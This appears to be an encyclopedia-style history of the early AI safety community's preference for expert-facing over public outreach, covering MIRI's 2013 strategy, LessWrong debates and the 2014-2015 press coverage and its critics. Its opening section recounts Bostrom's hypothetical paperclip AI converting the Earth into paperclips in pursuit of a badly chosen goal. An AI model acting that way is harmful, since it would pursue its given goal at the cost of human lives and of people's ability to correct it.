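# Early AI safety community norms against public outreach on AI risk, and their later reassessment

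## Who worried about AI before 2023, and whom they talked to

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, donors and writers who think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. It formed in the 2000s around a few small institutes and the internet forum LessWrong. Later it drew much of its money and staff from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. From about 2012 to 2022, most people in this network preferred to take their worries to AI researchers, academics, donors and officials rather than to the general public, mainly because they expected public warnings to backfire. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and people outside the network began discussing the subject on their own, many in the network reconsidered.

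### The argument

The worry rests on a comparison with other animals. People are neither very strong nor very fast, yet the survival of most other species now depends on human decisions, probably because of human intelligence. Suppose engineers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, and this leads to superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Humans might then depend on the AI's goals as other animals now depend on human ones. Making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has a reliable solution. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the danger with an AI that runs a factory and has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) summarizes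 how the AI converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. It pursues exactly the goal its makers gave it, but the goal was a bad one. Tests might not reveal such a fault in advance, since the harmful behaviour may emerge only when a capable system is used in the real world, and developers racing one another may skip precautions. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

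Some people who acted on this argument were unsure of it. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, called it "highly speculative" but still thought the danger worth preparing for. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10 per cent chance that, within twenty years, AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He thought a catastrophic accident unlikely even then, but made the subject a priority because the stakes were so high and so few people worked on it. Others were much gloomier. A warning like Karnofsky's, with two layers of probability and no date, is hard to fit into a headline, which probably explains some of the community's nervousness about the press.

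### The organizations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the institutes, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Institute turned to making such AI safe. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and found a major donor in the investor Peter Thiel, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum on rationality that became one of the Institute's main sources of recruits. The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and that April its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced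 that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 as a three-year project. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. The institute came to focus on AI almost by accident. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found the chapter on AI "getting out of hand", and that the chapter became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. According to the institute's farewell notice, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

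Two more institutes followed. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, though Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) put the formal launch in 2013. The centre's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would be the last invention humanity ever made. Good believed that human survival depended on building it, but the centre's founders wondered whether technology of this kind might end the species. In the United States, the physicist Max Tegmark and others launched the Future of Life Institute in May 2014.

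For most of these years the field was tiny. In 2009, when Katja Grace, who later founded the research project AI Impacts, went to stay with the people worried about AI in the South Bay, there were about twenty of them locally and many more commenting on the blogs. In 2015 GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. That year Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for grants to researchers, about five times their combined budgets.

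Concern about AI risk grew with effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011. The movement began with a strong interest in global poverty, but AI gained ground early. At a 2013 retreat of the Centre for Effective Altruism, speakers debated whether poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause, and extinction risk won over the most listeners. The money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They went to GiveWell for advice in 2011, and the collaboration became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and fully independent in 2017. The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and recounts this history in *Our History*.

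Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, explained on LessWrong in May 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Four years later he made AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy, and its grants in the area grew quickly. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* lists $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to the research company OpenAI in 2017, then $55 million over five years to a new policy centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in 2019. Because so much money came from one donor, its opinion of publicity mattered to anyone who hoped for a grant.

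### Experts first

These groups tried to persuade two broad kinds of audience. Public outreach is communication about AI risk aimed at people with no special role in AI, through mass media, popular books, video, campaigns or open events. Expert-facing work is communication aimed at AI researchers, academics, donors, company leaders and officials.

The Future of Life Institute addressed both the public and AI developers within eight months. It launched in 2014 with a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the actor Alan Alda questioned scientists about the benefits and risks of new technology. Tegmark (2014) posted the video and transcript online in *FLI launch event @ MIT*. In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI developers together in Puerto Rico with specialists in economics, law and ethics to agree on directions for research. Its first programme of research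 grants began the same year, according to the institute's *Our history*.

Outreach to experts could be even quieter. In the months before he published his case for the cause, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations, and 25 agreed. They sought out sceptics in particular but met fewer than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had never spent much time on the question, and were broadly supportive once they were asked about it. This was encouraging for a funder who wanted researchers to take up the problem, and it was achieved without attracting bad publicity.

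The quiet approach is the preference for this second kind of work over the first. It was a habit backed by arguments. The community had no written rule against talking to the public and no body that could have enforced one, so the evidence for the norm comes from what people did and how they later described the mood. *Alignment is hard communicating that is harder*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the movement's rough consensus as the belief that being blunt with the public about AI "would cause social havoc". The post also complained that the news never covered the topic, even though 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, ranked it first among the world's problems. That complaint was exaggerated, since newspapers had covered the topic heavily in 2014 and 2015.

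The habit extended to private life. *The social alignment problem*, a LessWrong post, describes how its writer struggled to explain the danger to a fellow computer enthusiast and concluded that the average person would be impossible to convince. For a long time the writer did not raise the subject with non-technical friends. When they finally talked about it, the friends agreed at once and finished some of the arguments themselves. Friends are a sympathetic audience, so this is little evidence of how the public would have reacted, but it shows that people could keep quiet because of an untested guess.

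How strongly people held to the habit depended on where they worked. Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, writes that it "never had a problem with outreach". Its members wrote for *New Scientist* and BBC Future, and some saw this as an academic duty. They worried about too much exposure, which took up time and could set off chains of misunderstanding. But Sandberg's frequent appearances in the British media were mostly about human enhancement, cryonics and extraterrestrial life, so the institute's ease with journalists did not necessarily mean it was campaigning about AI.

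Open Philanthropy was more guarded. Karnofsky believed that efforts to draw attention to AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage. He feared that this could lead to premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then turn against any discussion of the risks. He listed grants he hoped to make for technical research, policy analysis and training new specialists, but none for public communication.

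### The people who talked to the public anyway

The Singularity Institute was fairly public at first. It held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, starting at Stanford University, to discuss the future of AI with mixed audiences in the Bay Area and New York. It also ran an outreach blog, published interviews and put an introductory video on YouTube in 2007. Muehlhauser answered questions from the public on Reddit in August 2012. That December, Singularity University, a separate Californian organization, bought the Summit. Joshua Fox, who followed the Institute's work, approved because he thought the event had always been off-topic for the Institute. The Summits mostly predate the quiet approach, and their sale was an early sign of the change.

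Yudkowsky reached a popular audience with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that he published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the organization through it, but its subject was careful reasoning, and readers could finish it without learning much about AI. The most widely watched production of the period, the Future of Life Institute's short film *Slaughterbots*, was released in November 2017 and has had more than 100 million views. It also had a different focus, warning about autonomous weapons, a danger that is easy to picture and does not require a superintelligence.

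Others took the central argument to a general audience. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published a short popular book, *Smarter Than Us*, in 2014. In 2017, Rob Miles, a British science communicator, started a YouTube channel explaining alignment problems. From 2018, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on AI risk at the American news site Vox, for readers who mostly had never heard of LessWrong.

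Grace's case is perhaps the most instructive, because she got publicity without seeking it. In 2016 she led an expert-facing project, a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The press covered it, and Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, ranked the paper the sixteenth most discussed of 2017. The next year she talked about AI risk on television and radio during a summit in Chile, and she felt optimistic about talking to the public.

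Apart from the Summits and the film, these were efforts by one person or a handful. Most of their colleagues stayed with the experts, and they gave six main reasons, which different people combined in different ways:

- Talk of machines wiping out humanity sounded like science fiction, and ridicule could make the subject one that no serious scientist would touch.
- AI researchers would have to do the technical work and governments would ask their opinion, so it made sense to win them over before anyone else.
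- A warning about AGI might inspire ambitious people to build it first themselves, and so start a race in which developers cut back on safety.
- Publicity about how powerful AGI would be could attract states, armies or criminals who had so far paid no attention to it.
- The argument has many unfamiliar steps, and journalists and readers might pass on a garbled version that led to bad policy.
- If one political party took up the cause, its opponents might reject it for that reason alone, as many American conservatives had done with climate change.

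## MIRI's 2013 decision to do less public outreach

MIRI's leaders had a more ordinary reason for keeping quiet than any of these six. After years of talking to the public, they doubted that more of it would bring them much. They published their reasoning, with some figures, so theirs is the clearest documented case of an organization choosing to do less outreach.

### The sale of the Summit

The Singularity Summit regularly drew more than 800 scientists, entrepreneurs and academics, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, and *TIME* covered it in a front-page article. Its speakers included the AI researcher Peter Norvig, the philosopher David Chalmers and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to found the Summit and was chancellor of Singularity University. By mid-2012 the university had offered to buy the event. The Institute entered negotiations and provisionally decided to cut back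 its outreach if the sale went through and to keep running the Summit if it didn't. At that point, no one had published evidence that the Summits were poor value.

The sale closed in December 2012. Singularity University (2012) announced that it was also acquiring the Institute's brand and web address, so the Institute needed a new name. Most of the money went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The Institute used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI with humane values that stay stable as it improves itself. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser summed up the change with the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years mostly on "movement-building" and now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them.

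### The reasons MIRI gave

The renamed institute spent the first three months of 2013 planning, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. In its April strategy, MIRI (2013) credited its past outreach, especially the Summits, with bringing its mission to thousands of people, but gave two reasons for investing much less in such work. First, it was not clear that more public outreach had "high marginal value", meaning that another conference might add little to what the earlier ones had achieved. Second, the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were starting to do more outreach of their own, with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI pointed to the media coverage of the Cambridge centre in November 2012 as an example.

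These reasons have different consequences. If Oxford and Cambridge are better at public outreach, the public should still hear about AI risk, but from someone other than MIRI. Low marginal value is a reason for no one to do outreach, or at least no one with a similar message and audience. MIRI gave no figures for that marginal value in April.

MIRI also preferred mathematical research to outreach. Mathematicians could enjoy a clearly stated problem without believing anything about the dangers of AI, so research could win academic attention more easily than arguments about the future. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours, a quicker and clearer response than public talks usually get.

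### What the remaining outreach achieved

MIRI published the figures at the end of the year in *2013 in Review*, which Muehlhauser described as a personal and qualitative assessment. He distinguished direct outreach, which tells people about the problem of controlling a superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which teaches them ideas that make the problem easier to understand later, such as effective altruism or careful reasoning.

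Direct outreach had gone poorly. MIRI's staff gave general-audience talks at Stanford (about 40 people), Oxford (30), and the technology companies Facebook (20), Quixey (40) and Heroku (15). Muehlhauser had no specific evidence that these talks had helped, except by keeping MIRI in touch with people who already supported it. The exception was a summit for effective altruists, where about 50 people heard MIRI's case and some donations followed.

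MIRI also held two events in the Bay Area, a relaunch under its new name in April and a launch in September for James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book about AI risk. It invited several major journalists to each, but neither event led to a major press story. About 65 people came to the relaunch and 75 to the book launch, most of them close friends of MIRI. At networking events, staff tried several ways of explaining AI risk to strangers, with almost no success.

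MIRI's web traffic nearly doubled after it opened a new site in March 2013, even though it had cut its outreach that year. The old site averaged 14,843 unique visitors a month between July 2012 and February 2013, and the new one averaged 28,613. A visit is a weak sign of interest, however, and newsletter subscriptions grew by less than 10 per cent, to 10,024. Muehlhauser thought social media was worthwhile for keeping existing supporters engaged, but did not expect it to bring in new ones.

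### Inferential distance

Muehlhauser blamed inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believe and the claim a speaker wants them to accept. To agree that a small institute in Berkeley needs money to prevent a catastrophe, a listener has to accept every step of the argument about superintelligence, and then that mathematicians can do something useful about it decades ahead. Anyone who gets stuck at any point has no reason to help. Muehlhauser's standard talk covered effective altruism, the size of the stakes, the range of existential risks and Friendly AI in 25 minutes.

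A LessWrong user challenged this view in the discussion thread *MIRI strategy*, asking why MIRI had no plain pamphlet or video for the public. The user also asked what evidence MIRI had that ordinary people were so hard to persuade, since about twenty minutes of conversation had been enough to persuade the user. Muehlhauser replied that pamphlets work for charities that dig wells in Africa but not for MIRI, which had tried a four-page pamphlet that "accomplished nothing". He guessed that MIRI would need 100,000 pamphlets to get the five useful responses that a wells charity could get from 1,000.

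Muehlhauser also thought that direct appeals attracted the wrong listeners. In the Institute's early years, Yudkowsky had spoken to people directly about AI and drawn an audience that was interested in future technology but not especially good at reasoning. He would argue that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, or that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Muehlhauser compared the replies to a free-association exercise. So Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking, and then his Harry Potter novel. These attracted readers who wanted to reason better, and in MIRI's experience such readers were more likely to do something useful once they heard about AI.

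MIRI therefore tried to reach people indirectly. In 2013 it gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the novel's first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies, and it paid Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote more chapters. One of its researchers, Carl Shulman, gave research help and careers advice to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Muehlhauser believed had measurably increased funding for long-term causes, including AI. Whenever Muehlhauser saw someone donate or do useful research for the first time, he asked how they had come across MIRI or its friends. The most common answer was the novel, followed by the Sequences. For 2014 he planned even less direct outreach and more paperbacks.

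### Weaknesses in the evidence

The first-contact stories are weaker evidence than they look, because Muehlhauser collected them from people who had already become useful to MIRI and so missed everyone who encountered the same material and went away. They also omit the size of each audience. If the novel reached a hundred times as many people as the talks did, it would account for most first contacts even if a typical reader were much less likely to help than a typical listener. A fair comparison needed the number of people who encountered each kind of outreach. Ideally, it would also have included a control group who encountered neither, but MIRI had none.

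His other evidence for the novel was traffic to chapter 17 on its website, where the paperback stops. He estimated from this that 100 to 400 people a month came to the site after reading the paperback. They evidently enjoyed the story, but wanting to finish a Harry Potter novel doesn't show that they would go on to work on AI safety.

The talks reached about 195 people in all. Muehlhauser's guess about pamphlets implies that one reader in 20,000 would do something useful. Even if a talk were a hundred times as persuasive as a pamphlet, 195 listeners would yield about one such person, and failing to find that person within a few months would prove very little. Muehlhauser acknowledged some of this. He wrote that the value of these efforts was hard to measure, that he had not strongly expected results so soon, and that MIRI was still gathering data that might, though probably would not, overturn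 his conclusions. He still counted the lack of results as evidence against the talks. The effective altruists who did donate may have needed fewer steps of explanation, but many of them were also at a conference about doing good with their money.

Yudkowsky's experience with futurists covers more years and deserves more weight, but it was with only one kind of audience. An institute that had "Singularity" in its name and ran conferences with Kurzweil was bound to attract people who liked future technology. A newspaper article or television interview would have reached a different mix of people.

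The early work had also achieved something. In an interview (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Jaan Tallinn called pointing out the problem the Institute's most important contribution "by far" and said it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. The next year he helped found the Cambridge centre, one of two institutes whose outreach MIRI would soon rely on. He may have come by way of Yudkowsky's essays, in which case Muehlhauser could have counted him as a success of indirect outreach, but one such supporter could matter more than many failed pamphlets.

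The LessWrong thread also showed a disagreement about what counts as success. The user who wanted a pamphlet claimed to have found by testing that intelligent outsiders would take the risk seriously in less than an hour. When another commenter asked what "seriously" meant, the answer was someone who at first finds the idea ridiculous, then begins to accept the arguments and to worry, and agrees to read more. Muehlhauser was counting donors and researchers, so he and the user could both have been right. A million mildly worried people might be what a campaign for new laws needs, but they are of little use to an organization that needs a dozen gifted mathematicians. MIRI did not measure public opinion in 2013, because it was not trying to change it.

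MIRI's direct outreach in 2013 provides little evidence about mass media. Apart from a short article for the news site Quartz and an interview with the programme *Big Picture Science*, it consisted mainly of talks, small events, websites and e-books. Two local gatherings produced no press stories, which shows that MIRI could not easily get into the news, but not how readers would have reacted to coverage. If one person in 20,000 was ready to do something useful, as Muehlhauser estimated, an audience of two million would contain a hundred such people, and a broadcaster would pay most of the cost of reaching them. His estimate was a rough guess, but a hundred recruits would have been a large number for the AI safety community of 2013.

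### The conversations with Karnofsky

Karnofsky, whose views would soon strongly influence the field's funding, met MIRI's leaders twice while they were adopting the new strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to the October 2013 meeting. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), contains a long argument about raising awareness among academics and officials, not the general public.

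Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for a small team and wanted it to become an academic field on the scale of string theory. He said MIRI could help most by "raising the profile of this issue in the right academic community". Yudkowsky was doubtful, partly because the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had tried to engage academics and, in his view, failed. He was no more hopeful about politicians. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, climate change, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments stopped understanding somewhere between engineered viruses and nanotechnology. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, arguing that once somebody says a technology has military implications, it is not so hard to get powerful people's backing.

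Amodei came closest to proposing ordinary persuasion, suggesting that MIRI explain in English why people should care and what the problem was, and trust smart readers to do the rest. Yudkowsky answered that testing this would take resources and that he did not expect it to work.

The same conversation shows how little AI could do at the time. Yudkowsky supposed that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Amodei imagined that Google might build a system that saw about as well as a person within ten or twenty years. If specialists spoke of AI in these terms, a lay audience had to take the idea of a machine that thinks as well as people almost entirely on trust. ChatGPT later made that part of the explanation much shorter, so MIRI's doubts about talking to strangers could have been sound in 2013 but out of date ten years later.

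The January 2014 meeting dealt mostly with how much the far future matters, according to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). In the full transcript, *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky said that societies do not invest in prevention until something has gone wrong on a large enough scale. His example was a home-made virus, whose escape would produce a public outcry, but he thought the pattern held for AI as well. If he was right, a public warning issued before any accident would achieve little.

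In June, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) cut outreach further and left most of it to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, the Future of Life Institute, Barrat, and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley. Muehlhauser now considered the strategy "tested and validated". Three of those institutes had been substantially successful with the public, partly because of their university ties, and he had heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what technical work they could do. This was good evidence for the point about prestige, but it weakened the doubt about marginal value, since public outreach was apparently helping to send MIRI the researchers it wanted. Muehlhauser had also misjudged the year's biggest opportunity, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had classed it as outreach to researchers because it was a scholarly monograph, but it became a bestseller. MIRI kept its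 focus on research for most of the next decade, until it announced a turn back towards policy and the public (MIRI, 2024).

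## Fear of ridicule, and the press coverage of 2014 and 2015

MIRI cut its public outreach because it expected little benefit from more of it. Other people in the community feared that outreach could do damage by making the subject look ridiculous. Most listeners can't check an argument about superintelligence themselves, so they judge it partly by who is making it. When someone without a degree or a university post warns that machines may wipe out humanity, many listeners will dismiss the warning along with claims about flying saucers and perpetual motion. If a professor later makes the same case more carefully, those listeners will already associate it with people they don't take seriously.

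Bostrom told Khatchadourian (2015), for the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention*, that the topic had traditionally been "occupied by cranks". He thought this was a large part of why there had been so little serious work on it, since academics did not want to be taken for crackpots. If serious people stay away, cranks keep doing most of the talking, and the topic's bad reputation looks deserved.

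### The 2010 dispute on LessWrong

In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics raised this worry in the LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. The student compared the mind to the forum's voting system. A listener who hears an unbelievable claim marks down the speaker and then whatever else the speaker supports, even if the claim is true. The penalty is heavier when the speaker seems to want attention or status. The main example was Yudkowsky, who had said that if a meteorite hit him, colleagues would look after his project, but that he knew of nobody else who could take it over. Outsiders could not check this and were likely to hear it as boasting.

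The student had met many clever people at graduate school who might have helped to reduce existential risk. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him, and the student thought hearing of him had made them less willing to consider the subject. If so, Yudkowsky had increased the risk he was trying to reduce, and a donation to the Singularity Institute probably did more harm than good. The student advised donors to withhold their money until the Institute made its staff more careful. The student still wanted people to talk about existential risk, but with better manners.

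Carl Shulman thought the Institute had done the cause's reputation some harm but more good. The student understood Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, to believe that people who gave up on existential risk because of a few odd remarks were too irrational to be of much use.

The first commenter, a newcomer to the forum, called the post an understatement. Yudkowsky had recently deleted a post by a user called Roko, who left after the quarrel that followed, and the newcomer thought an outsider who read about it would reasonably suspect a cult. Two other readers compared LessWrong with the same two published checklists for recognizing cults, and one decided that it was probably a cult while the other decided that it probably wasn't.

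Several people defended Yudkowsky's manner. One used to watch his online video debates nervously, expecting him to dodge any question he couldn't answer "without sounding nuts", but had come to admire how directly he answered. This commenter argued that audiences notice insincerity, so training the staff to sound respectable would also hurt their credibility. Another had become interested in AI risk only because Yudkowsky's essays were so clear. The student had also met such people, but thought Yudkowsky put off more people than he attracted.

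One participant did not care about the average listener, preferring a few first-rate allies to a crowd who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing. MIRI took much the same view three years later. A newcomer asked what public awareness was for, since ordinary people can use less energy to slow global warming but have no similar way to help build a safe AI. Someone replied that officials, investors and young people choosing careers could matter a good deal.

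The most awkward comment for the Institute was that its problem went deeper than public relations. The commenter argued that scientists who study epidemics learn to justify their claims because they have to satisfy reviewers and win grants, and that the Institute had not been through anything similar. In a later thread, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a commenter made a similar complaint, noting that a visitor to the Institute's website would find no peer-reviewed journal articles from its ten years of work.

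The dispute could not show how many people Yudkowsky had put off, because few of them would have been reading LessWrong, and the student gave no numbers for those at graduate school. By October the student had partly backed down. *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* lists eight of the student's own mistakes, including publishing during the Singularity Summit, when the Institute's staff were too busy to reply. Long conversations with Shulman had also corrected some "crucial misconceptions" about the Institute's work. In February 2014 the student added a note to the original post saying that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and that they did not apply to MIRI in its new form.

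### The warnings and the headlines

Three months later, the subject began to gain well-known advocates. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking signed an opinion article with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The Independent published it as *Stephen Hawking*, a headline that left out the other three, including Russell, the only AI researcher among them. The article was timed to the release of *Transcendence*, a film with Johnny Depp. They wrote that people would not simply promise to leave the lights on if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, and warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction.

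On 2 August Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference asked him about AI. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he said it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and suggested some national or international oversight. He added, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and compared its makers to the man in the story who is sure his pentagram and holy water will protect him.

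Hawking went further on 2 December. Asked about the new software that helped him speak, which used a simple form of AI, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* balanced this with the view of a chatbot's inventor, who expected people to stay in charge for a good while. In January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how great a threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quoted his reply that he was "in the camp that is concerned" and didn't understand why some people were not.

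Musk, Hawking and Gates were all answering questions, on occasions that were mainly about other subjects. None of them was following a plan made by MIRI or the Oxford institute, although Musk and Gates both recommended Bostrom's book. The community could discourage its own members from speaking publicly, but it had no control over what outsiders like Musk said.

Many editors illustrated the story with robots. Truthdig's *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* carried a still from *Terminator 3*, and Silicon UK's *Bill Gates* put a picture of a robot chase, captioned "Crush, kill, destroy", beside Gates's Reddit answer. Musk's own words gave editors some encouragement. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*, a report on his MIT remarks, directed readers to a related story in which he said he was afraid of a "Terminator"-like catastrophe.

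Milder statements got similar treatment. In January 2015 a group that included many leading AI researchers published an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) found nothing ominous in it and attacked the technology site CNET and the BBC for their alarming headlines. Musk and Hawking signed both that letter and one in July calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles about the July letter, which raised a quite different worry. A casual reader could easily have confused the two worries and concluded that Hawking's fear of AI was about autonomous weapons.

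Hawking, Musk and Gates were easy to criticize because they were not famous for AI research. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, a study of the warnings of 2014 to 2018, calls their expertise in other fields undeniable and their knowledge of AI questionable. The student of 2010 had wanted more credible speakers. These three were credible enough to get on the front page, but AI researchers could still treat them as amateurs.

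### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Many of the critics built AI systems for a living, and their most common objection was that the danger was too far off to be worth anyone's time. Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of this objection in February 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists there might suffer from crowding and pollution in a few hundred years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 and said that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

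Ng also had a technical reason. Translation programs had by then processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, which nobody had yet.

The Mars comparison is a good answer to the claim that a robot uprising is near, but a weaker one to Bostrom's argument. Overpopulation builds up over generations, and colonists who noticed it would have time to respond. Bostrom feared that making a superintelligence safe could take longer than building one, and that a mistake in its goals might be impossible to correct. If he was right, people have to start working on safety before they know when superintelligence will arrive.

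Other researchers were just as confident about the timing. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex". He accepted that the field would one day face deep philosophical questions but said, seven years before ChatGPT appeared, that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

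There was already reason to be cautious about such forecasts. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that a machine able to describe the content of a picture would take at least twenty more years of basic research. The next month Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. Russell liked to remind AI researchers that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk.

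Ng's guess of hundreds or even thousands of years did not represent his field either. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at some point this century but thought it very hard to say when.

Newspaper and magazine columnists often used a cruder version of the objection. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*. His review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), complains of numerous opinion pieces that claimed to debunk Musk and Gates by listing things that current AI could not do. One of his examples, from *Business Insider*, gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that intelligent robots would one day kill everyone. Bostrom had argued that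 highly intelligent systems might be decades away or more, and that keeping them safe was hard enough to justify serious research at once. He had never claimed that current AI was dangerous, so a reader could accept every item on such a list and still agree with him.

Brundage was a sympathetic reviewer, and he thanked Katja Grace for comments on his draft. He thought Bostrom had shown that the risk deserved study but had not settled whether one AI project could suddenly outstrip all the others, and he wanted more concrete proposals.

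### Objections to the mechanism

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax about malevolent AI in an essay republished on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He argued that recent progress in machine learning let computers sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but gave them no idea of what a cat is and no wants of their own. A Roomba can find its way around furniture and circle over a dirty patch until it is clean, but it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. In his view, a machine would need intentions, dexterous hands and a deep understanding of people before it could deliberately harm them. He thought this would most likely take centuries, and called worrying about it now "pure fear mongering".

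Brooks's essay explains well why nobody needed to fear the machines of 2014, but it does not fully answer Bostrom, whose paperclip machine is not malevolent. The machine would harm people because they are in the way of making paperclips. Brooks was right that even this AI would need to understand people well enough to outwit them, but it would not need to hate them. Ng also spoke of software that might "turn evil", and said most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness. Bostrom's argument does not require an AI to be evil, sentient or conscious.

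On timing, Brooks cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which he credited to MIRI, of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and a disproportionate number of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years, but if nobody can predict the date, Brooks could not be sure that it was centuries away either.

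LessWrong readers saw where the critics and the community were talking past each other. In a thread on Ng's interview, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, one commenter separated three questions: how soon AI would come, whether a very intelligent machine could have any goal at all, and what the commenter called "the Hollywood question". Ng had rejected Hollywood's robots and an early date, but he had not clearly addressed the question about goals, which the commenter considered one of the real disagreements between MIRI and other experts.

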